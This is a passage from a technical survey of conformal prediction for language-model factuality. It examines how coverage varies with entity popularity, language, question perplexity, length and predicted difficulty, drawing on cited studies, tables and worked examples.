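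Other entities have no page to look up. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a database built from a language model's statements. In a random sample of 1,000 of its entities, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. Some prompts also concern things that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models about 100 invented entities. GPT-5.4 produced facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. Because the "no entry found" group will contain both real entities without a page and invented ones, its calibration prompts should include both.

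Page views also depend on when they are counted. If someone wins an election after the training data ends, their page views rise but the model has no new information about them. Mozafari and colleagues therefore counted views only up to the end of 2024, when OLMo's training data ends. A single month, such as January 2023, can catch a brief spike in interest, so *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* uses a three-year average. The calibration prompts and new prompts need counts from the same period.

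Page views on English Wikipedia can also understate local fame. A singer who is famous in Tamil Nadu may have a short English article with few readers. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* samples Chinese entities from Chinese Wikipedia. Adding up views across all languages would better reflect the singer's fame, but a model trained mostly on English may still have read little about her. Since the variable is meant to estimate what the model has read, total views could be a worse predictor than English views, even if they measure her popularity more accurately.

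### Whether newer models still fail on obscure subjects

Giordano and Razniewski asked three models for everything they knew about 600 entities and checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured popularity by the number of statements in an entity's Wikidata entry. Precision is the share of a model's facts that the reference texts supported, and recall is the share of reference facts that the model produced:

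| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51% | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26% | 28% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 8% | 6% | 8% |

Popularity clearly predicted errors only for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 had less information about obscure entities, but its claims about them were about as accurate as its claims about popular ones. If its answers about famous people are longer and equally accurate per claim, they contain more false claims, so coverage could even be worse for famous people.

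Two features of the test may hide a stronger effect. The prompt told the models to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject, and in a related test GPT-5.4 did so for 32 of 100 people. A request for a biography usually doesn't give the model that option. The test also left out entities with short Wikipedia articles or fewer than ten Wikidata statements, so even its lowest group is fairly well documented. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), where the prompts were ordinary requests for biographies and included very rare names, Llama 3.1 70B was still much less accurate about rare people.

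Better claim scores could shrink the coverage gap even if the model keeps making the same errors. In *SpanUQ*'s training data, the average uncertainty of Qwen3-14B's statements was 0.48 for people with under 10,000 monthly views and 0.16 for those with over 100,000. An estimator that uses the model's internal states identified uncertain statements almost as well for the obscure group as for the famous one. A filter with such scores might not need a separate threshold for obscure people, though it would still delete more of what the model wrote about them.

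### When the system can search

So far, entity popularity still affects accuracy when a model looks things up, even though such a model depends less on what it read in training. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about images using Wikipedia and Wikidata. Its accuracy was 74% for entities with over 10,000 monthly page views and 41% for those with under 100. In 26% of the failures examined, the entity was missing from the collection the system searched, which was the largest identified category of failure. *With Argus Eyes* reports that search tools based on embeddings often fail to find rare entities even when a page about them exists.

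Pengpun and colleagues found that search helped with rare entities but could reduce overall accuracy in models that did not reason about the results. Reasoning without search made no significant difference for rare entities.

When a model uses search, an entity's rarity matters partly because the right page is missing or hard to find. The system can observe some of this directly, so it could condition on whether the search returned a page about the entity, or on how many relevant documents it found, without estimating anything about the training data. These studies measured accuracy, not coverage, so they don't show whether such a variable would reveal a gap in coverage.

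## Language, perplexity and length of the question

Every prompt has a language, a length and a perplexity, which measures how hard its words are for a language model to predict. A system can compute all three before the model answers, even for the many prompts that mention no entity whose page views a filter could look up.

### Detecting the language

A language detector is a small classifier that identifies the language of a text. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight of them. One of the best, ConLID, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 94 on professionally translated sentences but 59 on tweets. Another, GlotLID, scored 97 on children's stories in the languages with the most digital text and 63 in those with the least. Detection is therefore weakest in the languages where a coverage gap seems most likely.

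Bilingual people often mix languages in one sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Ojo and colleagues tested language detectors on such sentences and found that most detectors' top two predictions almost never included both languages. The best result was 16%, for sentences mixing Basque and Spanish.

Language detectors can also give different results for the same text. *Language Diversity* (2025) applied two of them to 994 posts from Reddit's Rwanda forum. GlotLID labelled 2.3% of the posts as Kinyarwanda, and AfroLID labelled 62.7%. A group called "questions in Kinyarwanda" would thus contain about 23 of these posts with GlotLID and 623 with AfroLID. Both detectors were nearly perfect on news articles.

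As with a topic classifier, the guarantee covers the groups the detector assigns, and it requires the same detector for calibration and new prompts. The guarantee can still fail if the calibration questions are clean prose and users write slang. Some prompts have no single correct label, such as an English request to summarise a letter in Somali. A fixed rule, such as using the language of the instruction, at least labels them consistently.

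Prompts that mix languages may need their own group. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that performance fell by about 11% on average when questions mixed two languages. In *Lost in the Mix* (2025), which put foreign nouns into English questions, the accuracy of LLaMA-70B fell only from 70% to 66% or 67%. Neither result concerns coverage. A filter could also hardly use this group while detectors fail to recognise mixed-language prompts.

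### Coverage by language

The clearest evidence of a coverage gap comes from a simple text classifier, not a language model. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) sorted news articles in 16 languages used in Africa into seven topics, using prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. With one threshold for all languages, overall coverage was 90.2%, but it was 77.5% for Somali, 83.7% for Tigrinya and 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. With a separate threshold for each language, coverage was between 89.1% and 91.0% for every language.

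The system assigned a topic only when the set contained exactly one, and otherwise sent the article to a person. The correction, a separate threshold, raised the share of Somali articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

Vangala and Navya also classified the sentiment of tweets, including some in two languages that were missing from the training data. With the shared threshold, coverage in these languages was 77.5% and 81.2%. The system was right on only about a third of the few tweets it labelled by itself, which is no better than guessing among three labels. Separate thresholds restored 90% coverage by sending at least 95% of the tweets to a person. A claim filter that did the equivalent would return a nearly empty answer.

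They recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. With 20 examples, coverage varied by about 6 points between calibration samples, compared with 3 points with 100 and 2 points with 200. The examples must also resemble what users send. For Moroccan Arabic, thresholds set on the tweet dataset's official development data gave only 79.8% coverage on its official test data, while random splits of the same data gave 90%.

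For a language model, the closest evidence is an exploratory test by Yao and colleagues, who built prediction sets from gpt-6-luna's probabilities for 59 possible intents. They used 150 digital-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and a 90% target:

| Language | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, own threshold | Sets with one intent, one threshold | Sets with one intent, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
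| English | 93% | 91% | 53% | 56% |
| Swahili | 87% | 95% | 27% | 7% |
| Javanese | 86% | 96% | 22% | 5% |
| Khmer | 84% | 94% | 30% | 8% |

With one threshold, coverage was below the target in 16 of the 51 languages and lowest in Khmer. But if true coverage were 91% in every language and the results were independent, chance alone would put about 17 languages below 90% in a test with 150 requests per language. Because the requests were translations of one another, coverage should vary less between languages than it would if the results were independent, so some of the differences are probably real. The test is too small to identify which languages have lower true coverage.

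Separate thresholds overshot the target in Swahili, Javanese and Khmer and left few sets with only one intent, partly because the interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. Most of the separate thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01, so a set had only one intent if all the other probabilities rounded to zero.

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, calibrated each language separately on medical exam questions and got coverage within 0.6 points of every target. Theory predicts this when languages are calibrated separately, so the result doesn't show whether a shared threshold would have failed. At 90% coverage, the prediction sets from Qwen2.5-7B contained 63% of the options on average in English and 78% in Arabic. Mariya does not attribute the difference to language, because the English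 and Arabic questions also differ in subject, level and number of options.

The same experiment shows how the scoring method can treat languages differently. Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, often answered with an Arabic letter. On the Arabic questions, counting only Latin letters captured 48% of its probability. Counting both Latin and Arabic letters captured 93% and changed its chosen answer on 35% of those questions. This hardly changed its accuracy, but it did change the scores that a conformal threshold depends on.

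All three experiments used a fixed list of possible answers. No published study appears to have measured coverage by language for free-form answers. The results may not carry over to them, because the conformity score in these experiments is one minus the probability of the correct label. A model that knows a language poorly usually gives correct labels lower probabilities, which raises the scores. In a claim filter, by contrast, poor knowledge of a language reduces coverage only if the resulting false claims get high scores.

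### Error rates and confidence in free-form answers

Models seem to make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Thoresen and Smart (2026) compared answers in English, Danish, German and Icelandic in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*. The smallest of their five models, Qwen3-0.6B, did worst in Icelandic, where about 60% of its answers contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally hallucinated less, but rates were still higher in the languages with less training data.

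Some confidence measures are also less reliable in some languages than in others. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared four measures on mathematics problems in several languages. Three had calibration errors that varied widely by language. The fourth came from asking the model in English whether its answer was correct, and its error was about 10% to 17% in every language. This error probably varied less because the model responded mostly to the English question rather than to the answer it was judging. A claim score that uses an English prompt could therefore look equally reliable in every language without being good in any. These findings are about calibration and do not show how coverage varies by language.

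Yao and colleagues tested translating each request into English first as a possible remedy. Among requests that the model classified correctly in both English and another language, they counted how often its confidence reached 0.9. Before translation, its confidence reached that level 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often for the English version, depending on the interface. After translation, the difference was 0.8 to 1.4 points. A filter that translated its prompts would need to be recalibrated on the translations, and nuance lost in translation could cause new errors.

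### When the fact-checker causes the gap

The software that checks claims in most large experiments may be worse in some languages.

Suppose that 90% of the filtered answers in both English and Icelandic contain no false claim, and each answer keeps five claims. The checker's only error is to mark 2% of true Icelandic claims as false. If these mistakes are independent, an Icelandic answer with no false claims passes with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Measured coverage in Icelandic is then about 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, which is 9 points lower than in English even though true coverage is the same.

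Calibrating with these labels causes further problems. If the checker rejects one true claim with a score of 0.95, the prompt's conformity score can rise to 0.95. An Icelandic threshold computed from such scores would delete true claims because of the checker's errors.

The checker can also miss false claims, which hides real gaps in coverage. If true coverage in Icelandic were 80% and the checker missed the false claims in half of the failed answers, measured coverage would be 90%.

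Thoresen and Smart detected hallucinations with classifiers trained on synthetic errors, so some of the difference for Icelandic could come from the classifier. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) also used a trained detector to estimate hallucination rates in 30 languages. The rates were similar whether people or a language model labelled the test data, but the paper checked this only for five languages with plenty of data. The detector is most likely to fail in languages with less data.

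Checkers that search for evidence may also work less well on text that mixes languages. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026), the search model e5-large-v2 scored 60 on ranking documents by relevance, but only 26 when the text mixed Japanese and English. A fact-checker built on such a model might miss the evidence for a true claim and count the claim as false, although the experiment did not test this.

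One way to test the checker separately is to give it claims whose truth is already known. *Multi-FAct* (2024) took English texts that people had fact-checked, translated them with GPT-4 and ran its checker on the translations. Because translation should not change whether a claim is true, any drop in agreement with the human labels would suggest a problem with the checker or the translation. Agreement dropped little in the languages tested. However, a current checker needs its own test, and GPT-4's translations may be easier to check than a weaker model's own writing in those languages.

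In the other check, native speakers judge a random sample of the model's real answers in each language without seeing the checker's verdicts, and their judgements replace those verdicts in the coverage calculation. If the gap between languages disappears, the checker caused it; otherwise, the model or its claim scores did. The judges need equally good reference texts in every language.

### Perplexity of the question

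A language model gives each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token)),

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a question has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, so the logarithms sum to −5.55 and average −1.39. The perplexity is exp(1.39) = 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a typing error lowers the last probability to 1/4,096, the perplexity rises to 16, although the question still means the same.

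Perplexity can be computed for the question or the answer. The perplexity of an answer measures how confidently the model wrote it, so it can serve as a claim score. The perplexity of the question does not depend on the answer and could serve as a conditioning variable. A high value might indicate an unfamiliar subject, and if so, it would work like entity popularity without requiring a page lookup.

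The evidence for this is weak. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether question perplexity separates questions that a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The table gives the probability that a question of the second kind has the higher perplexity, so 50% is no better than chance:

| Model | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | SciQ (science) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
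|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 3.8B | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| Llama, 8B | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| Qwen, 14B | 59% | 60% | 54% |

On the mathematics problems, the perplexity of Qwen's answers reached 66%, compared with 54% for the questions.

The relationship can even be reversed. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) used the average negative log probability of the prompt's tokens, which is the logarithm of perplexity, to predict hallucinations. Hallucinations were often more common for prompts with low values. This can happen because a question that is easy to read can still be hard to answer. "When was Brenda Johnston born?" consists of common words and two common names, so its perplexity may be low even if the model has never read about her.

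The idea that low perplexity helps comes partly from comparisons between different wordings of the same instruction. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) compared wordings such as "What is this article about?" and "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" For the model OPT-175B on this news task, wordings with lower perplexity were much more accurate (correlation −0.77), but the correlation was slightly positive for film reviews and offensive tweets. In *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024), lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on most tasks, but not on the news task where Gonen and colleagues had found the strongest link. Even a consistent result would only help someone choose a wording, and would not show which of two different questions is riskier.

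No published study appears to condition coverage on question perplexity.

### What else changes perplexity

Perplexity depends on how the tokeniser splits words into tokens. Suppose a model gives a rare word a probability of 1/64. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 64. If it is three tokens with probabilities 1/16, 1/2 and 1/2, the product is still 1/64, but the perplexity is 4. Many tokenisers split words in less common languages into more pieces, so perplexity can differ between languages even when the model gives the words the same probability.

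A model trained mostly on English may also predict text in other languages less well. A group of high-perplexity prompts could then consist mainly of prompts in other languages, along with some that contain typing errors, pasted tables or text in capitals. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) measures perplexity token by token to find which words account for the difference between two prompts. The same method could show whether a high value comes from the subject of a question or from its formatting.

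The length of the question also affects perplexity. The first words of a text are usually hard to predict because the model has little context, and they make up a larger share of a short question. In *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025), adding context to sentences generally lowered their perplexity. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids the tokenisation problem, but *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that likelihood was still correlated with text length after this adjustment.

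Perplexity can also be hard to obtain, because many commercial interfaces do not return probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, even if they return them for the answer. A filter could instead compute perplexity with an open model, for both calibration and new prompts. But the variable then measures how poorly the open model predicts the prompt, which may be a poor guide to the model that answers.

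### Length of the question

Length is the easiest variable to compute, and Cherian and colleagues used the number of characters as one of their features for medical questions. A long question may contain several requests, or conditions that the answer must satisfy, which would make errors more likely. But it may also contain background that makes the answer easier to get right.

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied 369,837 questions put to GPT-4o. They rewrote each question six times and called it risky if the model hallucinated on at least four versions. Longer questions were less risky overall (correlation −0.27), but among open-ended questions risk rose with length. Risk stayed low when the task was to extract an answer from a given text, and was in between for multiple choice.

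The overall correlation therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks. A filter calibrated on this mix might apply a looser threshold to long questions, which would be wrong for a service that receives only open-ended questions.

A question's content predicted risk better than its length did. In the same study, the odds of a higher risk category were 2.4 times as high for questions that lacked specific details, and about a third as high for questions that were clearly answerable. Rare words raised the odds by only 10%, which is another reason to expect little from perplexity.

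*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 mental-health prompts that led Llama 3.3 to hallucinate with 76 that did not, matched on the user's background, the topic and the tone. The first group averaged 21.9 words and the second 17.1. But the first group was also written at a higher reading level (grade 12.7 compared with 10.1), so length may not have been the cause.

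Longer prompts also led to more omissions, such as missing advice about where to get help in a crisis. Omissions occurred in 13.2% of responses and hallucinations in 6.5%. Omissions do not reduce coverage, and a claim filter cannot repair them.

Question length is also hard to compare across languages. A question in Chinese usually has far fewer characters than its English translation, so a threshold that varies with character count would differ between the two versions even though they mean the same thing. Length is worth testing as a feature because it takes almost no effort to measure, but the test should compare questions in the same language and of the same type.

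### A test for free-form answers

An experiment could settle whether language and question perplexity matter for coverage of free-form answers:

1. Collect questions written by native speakers of several languages, and translate each one into all the others. This way, no language consists only of translations. The precaution matters because most of the requests used by Yao and colleagues were originally English. When they tried requests written in 16 African languages, the model was still more often confident about the English versions, which were now the translations.
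2. Let the model answer every version, and have native speakers check the claims, or at least enough of them to measure the automatic checker's errors in each language.
3. Divide the questions into a calibration half and a test half, keeping all versions of a question together. Compute one threshold from the first half and measure coverage in each language on the second.
4. Within each language and type of task, sort the test questions into five equal bands by perplexity and compare coverage between them, checking that the bands contain questions of similar length.
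5. Add the logarithm of perplexity to a feature map Φ(X) that already contains language, task type and length. See whether coverage in the bands moves closer to the target.

If coverage differs between perplexity bands only when all languages are pooled, perplexity is a proxy for language, and language is the better variable because people can understand it. With 1,000 test questions in a language, each band has 200, and the measured coverage in each band has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. An experiment of that size would detect a gap like the one for Somali news but could easily miss a gap of 3 points.

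## Predicted difficulty and disagreement among sampled answers

Language, length and perplexity are at best indirect signs that a model will fail on a question. A system can also estimate the chance of failure directly, without the answer key, and condition on that estimate.

### Estimating difficulty without the answer key

| Estimate | How the system computes it | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | A classifier trained on earlier questions with checked answers predicts whether the model will succeed | Before the model answers |
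| Answer entropy | The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread | After sampling |
| Verifier loss | A separate model scores every sampled answer, and the system averages the scores | After sampling and scoring |

The network that Rubashevskii and colleagues train on embeddings is a predictor of this kind, but it predicts how strict the filter must be rather than whether the answer is right.

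If a share p_k of the sampled answers falls in group k, the entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. Low entropy shows that the model answers consistently, but those answers may still be wrong.

The verifier's loss is lower for better answers, so a high average loss can mean that most of the sampled answers are wrong. It can also mean that the verifier assigns too high a loss to answers to that type of question.

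### From verifier scores to a threshold

Ye and colleagues call their method Conditional Factuality Control. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it works like this:

1. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, writes five solutions to each calibration problem.
2. A verifier with 72 billion parameters gives each solution a loss between 0 and 1.
3. The answer key shows which solutions are correct. The lowest loss among the correct ones is the problem's success score, S.
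4. The mean loss of all five solutions, right or wrong, is the difficulty estimate, T.
5. Quantile regression predicts a high quantile of S from the feature map Φ(X) = [1, T, T²]. The threshold is therefore a curve, β₀ + β₁T + β₂T². This step includes the correction of Gibbs and colleagues for the new prompt's unknown score.
6. For a new problem, the system samples and scores five solutions, computes T and keeps every solution with a loss at or below the curve.

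Only step 3 needs the answer key, and it applies only to the calibration problems.

Suppose the fitted curve is 0.05 + 0.8T + 0.5T²:

| Problem | Losses, in the order sampled | T | Threshold | Solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 4 |
| Hard | 0.50, 0.30, 0.70, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 4 |

If the only correct solution to the hard problem has a loss of 0.60, the curve keeps it. A single threshold of 0.45 would keep all five solutions to the easy problem but only one incorrect solution to the hard problem.

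An empty set of candidates counts as a failure, but an empty answer from a claim filter does not. Coverage of hard questions therefore requires showing users longer lists of candidates, whereas a claim filter would delete text.

As with question length, a guarantee for the three terms of the feature map doesn't fix coverage at each level of T.

### Worst-group coverage

Ye and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on GSM8K and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They report the coverage of the worst-covered group. The groups were ten equal bins of difficulty in the simulation, five equal bins of T for GSM8K, and two groups for TriviaQA. Each cell gives worst-group coverage, followed by the average number of answers in a set:

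| Method | Simulation, 90% target | GSM8K, 95% target | TriviaQA, 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of top-ranked answers for every prompt | 58.2%; 16.00 | 86.5%; 1.00 | 55.9%; 1.00 |
| One threshold | 57.4%; 16.71 | 79.9%; 4.73 | 49.3%; 0.90 |
| Fitted threshold without the conformal correction | 84.3%; 15.72 | 88.5%; 4.01 | 68.7%; 0.97 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, truncated set | – | 88.5%; 2.35 | 62.8%; 0.88 |
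| Conditional Factuality Control, full set | 88.7%; 15.53 | 88.9%; 4.08 | 68.9%; 0.97 |
| Full set with a safety margin | 89.1%; 15.87 | 88.8%; 4.59 | 69.2%; 0.99 |

A single threshold clearly performs poorly on the hardest prompts in all three tests, and varying it with difficulty recovers much of the loss. The improvement is largest in the simulation, but there the method uses each prompt's true difficulty, which real systems can only estimate.

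On GSM8K, coverage in the worst group stays about six points below the 95% target. The version with a safety margin keeps an average of 4.59 of the five solutions but covers only 88.8% of that group. Probably about a tenth of the hardest problems had no correct solution among the five, in which case no threshold could reach 95%.

On GSM8K, returning only the top-ranked solution (the top row of the table) covers 96.4% of all problems and 86.5% of the worst group. With a 90% target, the truncated version of Conditional Factuality Control covers 90.2% overall and 86.4% of the worst group, and it returns 1.49 solutions on average. The simple rule is at least as good on all three measures. Ranking compares solutions to the same problem, so it isn't affected if the verifier scores all of them too low. On TriviaQA, where the top-ranked answer covers only 55.9% of the worst group, the conditional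 threshold is much better.

Ye and colleagues also prove that a threshold based on difficulty can produce smaller sets on average than a single threshold. The proof assumes that raising coverage by a point adds no more answers on hard prompts than on easy ones. That is doubtful, since hard prompts have more wrong answers that could be accepted. In their simulation, the sets were smaller only at the 90% target. They grew from 9.3 answers to 10.4 at the 80% target, and from 6.0 to 7.5 at the 70% target. More even coverage may well be worth the larger sets.

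The safety margin comes from a further theorem about a rule that is calibrated once and then deployed. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, coverage averaged over all prompts meets the target. The theorem does not guarantee coverage for any particular group. The simulation sets δ to 0.90, which taken literally means the guarantee has to hold with a probability of only 0.10. Perhaps 0.90 was meant to be the confidence level, 1 − δ.

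### What truncation loses

The truncated version goes through the accepted answers in the order the model wrote them and stops after the one with the lowest loss. In the hard problem above, it stops after the second solution, which has a loss of 0.30. The correct solution came fourth, so the set no longer contains it.

The coverage theorem applies only to the full set. On TriviaQA, the truncated version misses its overall target as well as its target for the hard group:

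| Target | Truncated set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.2% | 79.6% |
| 75% | 72.7% | 74.8% |
| 70% | 68.4% | 69.6% |

On GSM8K, truncation removed over a third of the solutions and lowered coverage only slightly, from 95.0% for the full set to 94.8%. The mathematics verifier usually gives its lowest loss to a correct solution if there is one, so the solutions after that one are rarely needed for coverage. Truncation is therefore reasonable with a verifier that ranks well, but its coverage needs to be measured separately.

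### Groups built from the fitted variables

For TriviaQA, the feature map divides prompts into two groups. Ye and colleagues rank the prompts by answer entropy and by the highest verifier loss among the sampled answers, and take the larger of the two ranks. They put the top 7.5% in the hard group, using a cutoff computed on the calibration split.

The evaluation uses the same two groups, so the 69% in the table was expected, as was the coverage in the page-view bins that had their own indicators. The result for the single threshold is more informative. It covers 69.5% of all prompts but only 49.3% of the hard group, which implies about 71% for everyone else. Entropy and verifier loss together identify a small group with a shortfall of about 20 points that barely shows in the overall figure.

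The GSM8K test is less circular, because three terms cannot guarantee correct coverage in five bins. But the bins are still based on T, and grouping the problems another way, such as by type, could show different coverage.

Ye and colleagues also compared three feature maps on TriviaQA at the 70% target:

| Feature map | Worst group, truncated set | Worst group, full set with a safety margin |
|---|---|---|
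| Constant and entropy | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Constant and highest verifier loss | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| The two groups | 62.8% | 69.2% |

With entropy alone, the truncated version did worse than the single threshold's 49.3%. Truncation explains much of this, since the full set did slightly better than the single threshold.

The grading probably favours the third map too, because all three maps seem to have been graded on the two groups that define it. The single threshold has a worst-group coverage of 49.3% in every comparison, and that figure should have varied if each map had been graded on groups made from its own variables. Under this grading, a map based on entropy would have to equalise coverage for a group that depends partly on verifier loss, which the map doesn't use. The comparison therefore shows only that entropy can't stand in for this particular group, not that it is a poor variable.

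### A better score or a better threshold

A threshold that varies with T is equivalent to a fixed threshold on a different score, because keeping answers whose loss V is at most g(T) is the same as keeping those for which V − g(T) is at most zero. One could therefore see the method as a way to make the verifier's losses comparable between prompts.

T can do this only because it pools several answers. With one sampled answer, T is that answer's loss, so T adds no information about the prompt beyond the loss.

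The third row of the results table separates the effect of the varying threshold from that of the conformal correction. On TriviaQA, the fitted threshold without the correction raises worst-group coverage from 49.3% to 68.7%. The correction adds 0.2 points on TriviaQA and about half a point on GSM8K, both less than the variation between random splits. The correction should be small with few features and a large calibration set, as with Liu and Wu's biographies.

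The correction can't plausibly explain the 4.4-point gain in coverage in the simulation, because it adds only one prompt to a regression on 10,000 calibration prompts. The two methods must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the shape of the curve they fitted. Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to the correction, but their results on real questions don't support this.

In these tests, nearly all the practical benefit comes from adjusting the scores for difficulty. The correction makes the guarantee provable, but a guarantee about problems with a mean verifier loss of 0.6 means little to an outsider. A prompt's T also changes with the model, the verifier and the sampling settings.

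Grouping questions explicitly by difficulty can still be worthwhile. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that may decline to answer and must keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. The method sets thresholds at several levels, from all questions down to groups defined by subject and estimated difficulty. On a science exam benchmark, two small models stayed within the limit in all 500 resampled trials. Without the difficulty level, they exceeded it in 11% of trials, no better than with a single threshold. However, the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower with the full method than with the single threshold, and on a harder benchmark one of the models declined every question.

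### Samples and verifier calls

Computing T for a new GSM8K problem takes five generated solutions and five verifier calls. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to model size, so scoring a solution with a 72-billion-parameter verifier takes about nine times as much compute as writing it with an 8-billion-parameter model. Generating and scoring five solutions therefore takes about 50 times as much compute as generating one without scoring it.

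Sampling more solutions helped little. When Ye and colleagues increased the number of sampled solutions from five to 20, worst-group coverage rose from 86.4% to 87.7%, against a target of 90%. The truncated sets grew from 1.5 solutions to 3.8.

Anyone who already samples and scores several answers can compute T without extra sampling or scoring. For others, the fair comparison is with using the same compute on a stronger model. Entropy requires only the samples and some way to decide which of them mean the same thing, so it can be computed without a verifier.

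### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Entropy can miss errors that a model repeats across samples, and verifier loss may catch them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated the original wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They measured how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a correct one, where 50% is chance. Across four models on science and trivia questions, this happened 82% to 92% of the time for inconsistent errors and 36% to 54% of the time for self-consistent ones.

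The second range follows almost from the definition. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, entropy is close to zero, and no correct answer can have much less. The frequency of these self-consistent errors matters more. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Entropy therefore misses a larger share of the remaining errors in larger models.

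This may be worse in newer models that reason before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent. It also describes an earlier test of gpt-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even on questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time.

A claim filter that scores claims by agreement among samples gives high scores to false claims that every sample repeats, so its coverage might be worst for low-entropy answers, which look easy. If so, a regression fitted to the calibration data would show this, but manually making the filter stricter for high-entropy answers would correct the wrong group. Nobody should rely on this prediction before measuring coverage by entropy.

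A second model helps because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also trained error detectors on models' internal states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a detector that used the model's own states ranked an error above a correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 87% for one that used the states of Llama 3.1 70B. These results favour verifier loss over entropy if the verifier is a different and preferably larger model.

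### Questions that no threshold can cover

A learned predictor can estimate difficulty before the system samples any answers. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) trained a logistic regression to predict whether a question is "matchable", meaning that a correct answer will appear among the samples. Its inputs are the question's embedding and surface features such as its length and first word. To produce the samples, each model wrote five rewordings of a question and ten answers to each rewording, and software grouped the 50 answers by meaning.

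Questions that the predictor expects to be matchable form a group with its own threshold. If a share ρ of that group turns out not to be matchable, Azizi proves that coverage lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. In a check with a language model as judge, stricter cutoffs on the predicted probability gave smaller and better groups:

| Cutoff | Share of questions in the group | Not matchable (ρ) | Highest possible coverage |
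|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 27% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 16% | 84% |

None of these groups can reach 90% coverage. In the main experiment, which used a simpler matching rule, average coverage was 74% in the predicted group and 65% over all questions. Coverage was higher in the predicted group because its questions are easier, not because the grouping improved coverage. The 74% average excludes evaluations in which the predictor failed and the experiment used the true labels instead.

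Azizi also let the threshold grow with entropy-based measures of uncertainty, with almost no effect. Before any adjustment for the main measure, about 98% of the sets already contained every distinct answer the model had sampled. Varying that measure's weight over a wide range changed the size of fewer than 4% of the sets. When the correct answer is missing from the samples, difficulty is useful for choosing whether to search for it, ask a stronger model or decline, rather than for setting a threshold.

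The predictor was weak. Given one matchable and one unmatchable question, it ranked them correctly about 62% of the time in the judged check. For PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, adding the entity's popularity to a predictor based on surface features raised this figure from 69% to 80%. Popularity is therefore useful both as an input to predicted difficulty and as a separate variable.

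Difficulty was partly shared between models. A predictor trained on one model's results ranked another model's questions correctly 78% of the time, compared with 80% for the model it was trained on. Both figures are too high because they come from the questions used for training, but the small difference suggests that a learned predictor might transfer to a new model better than a list of weak topics would.

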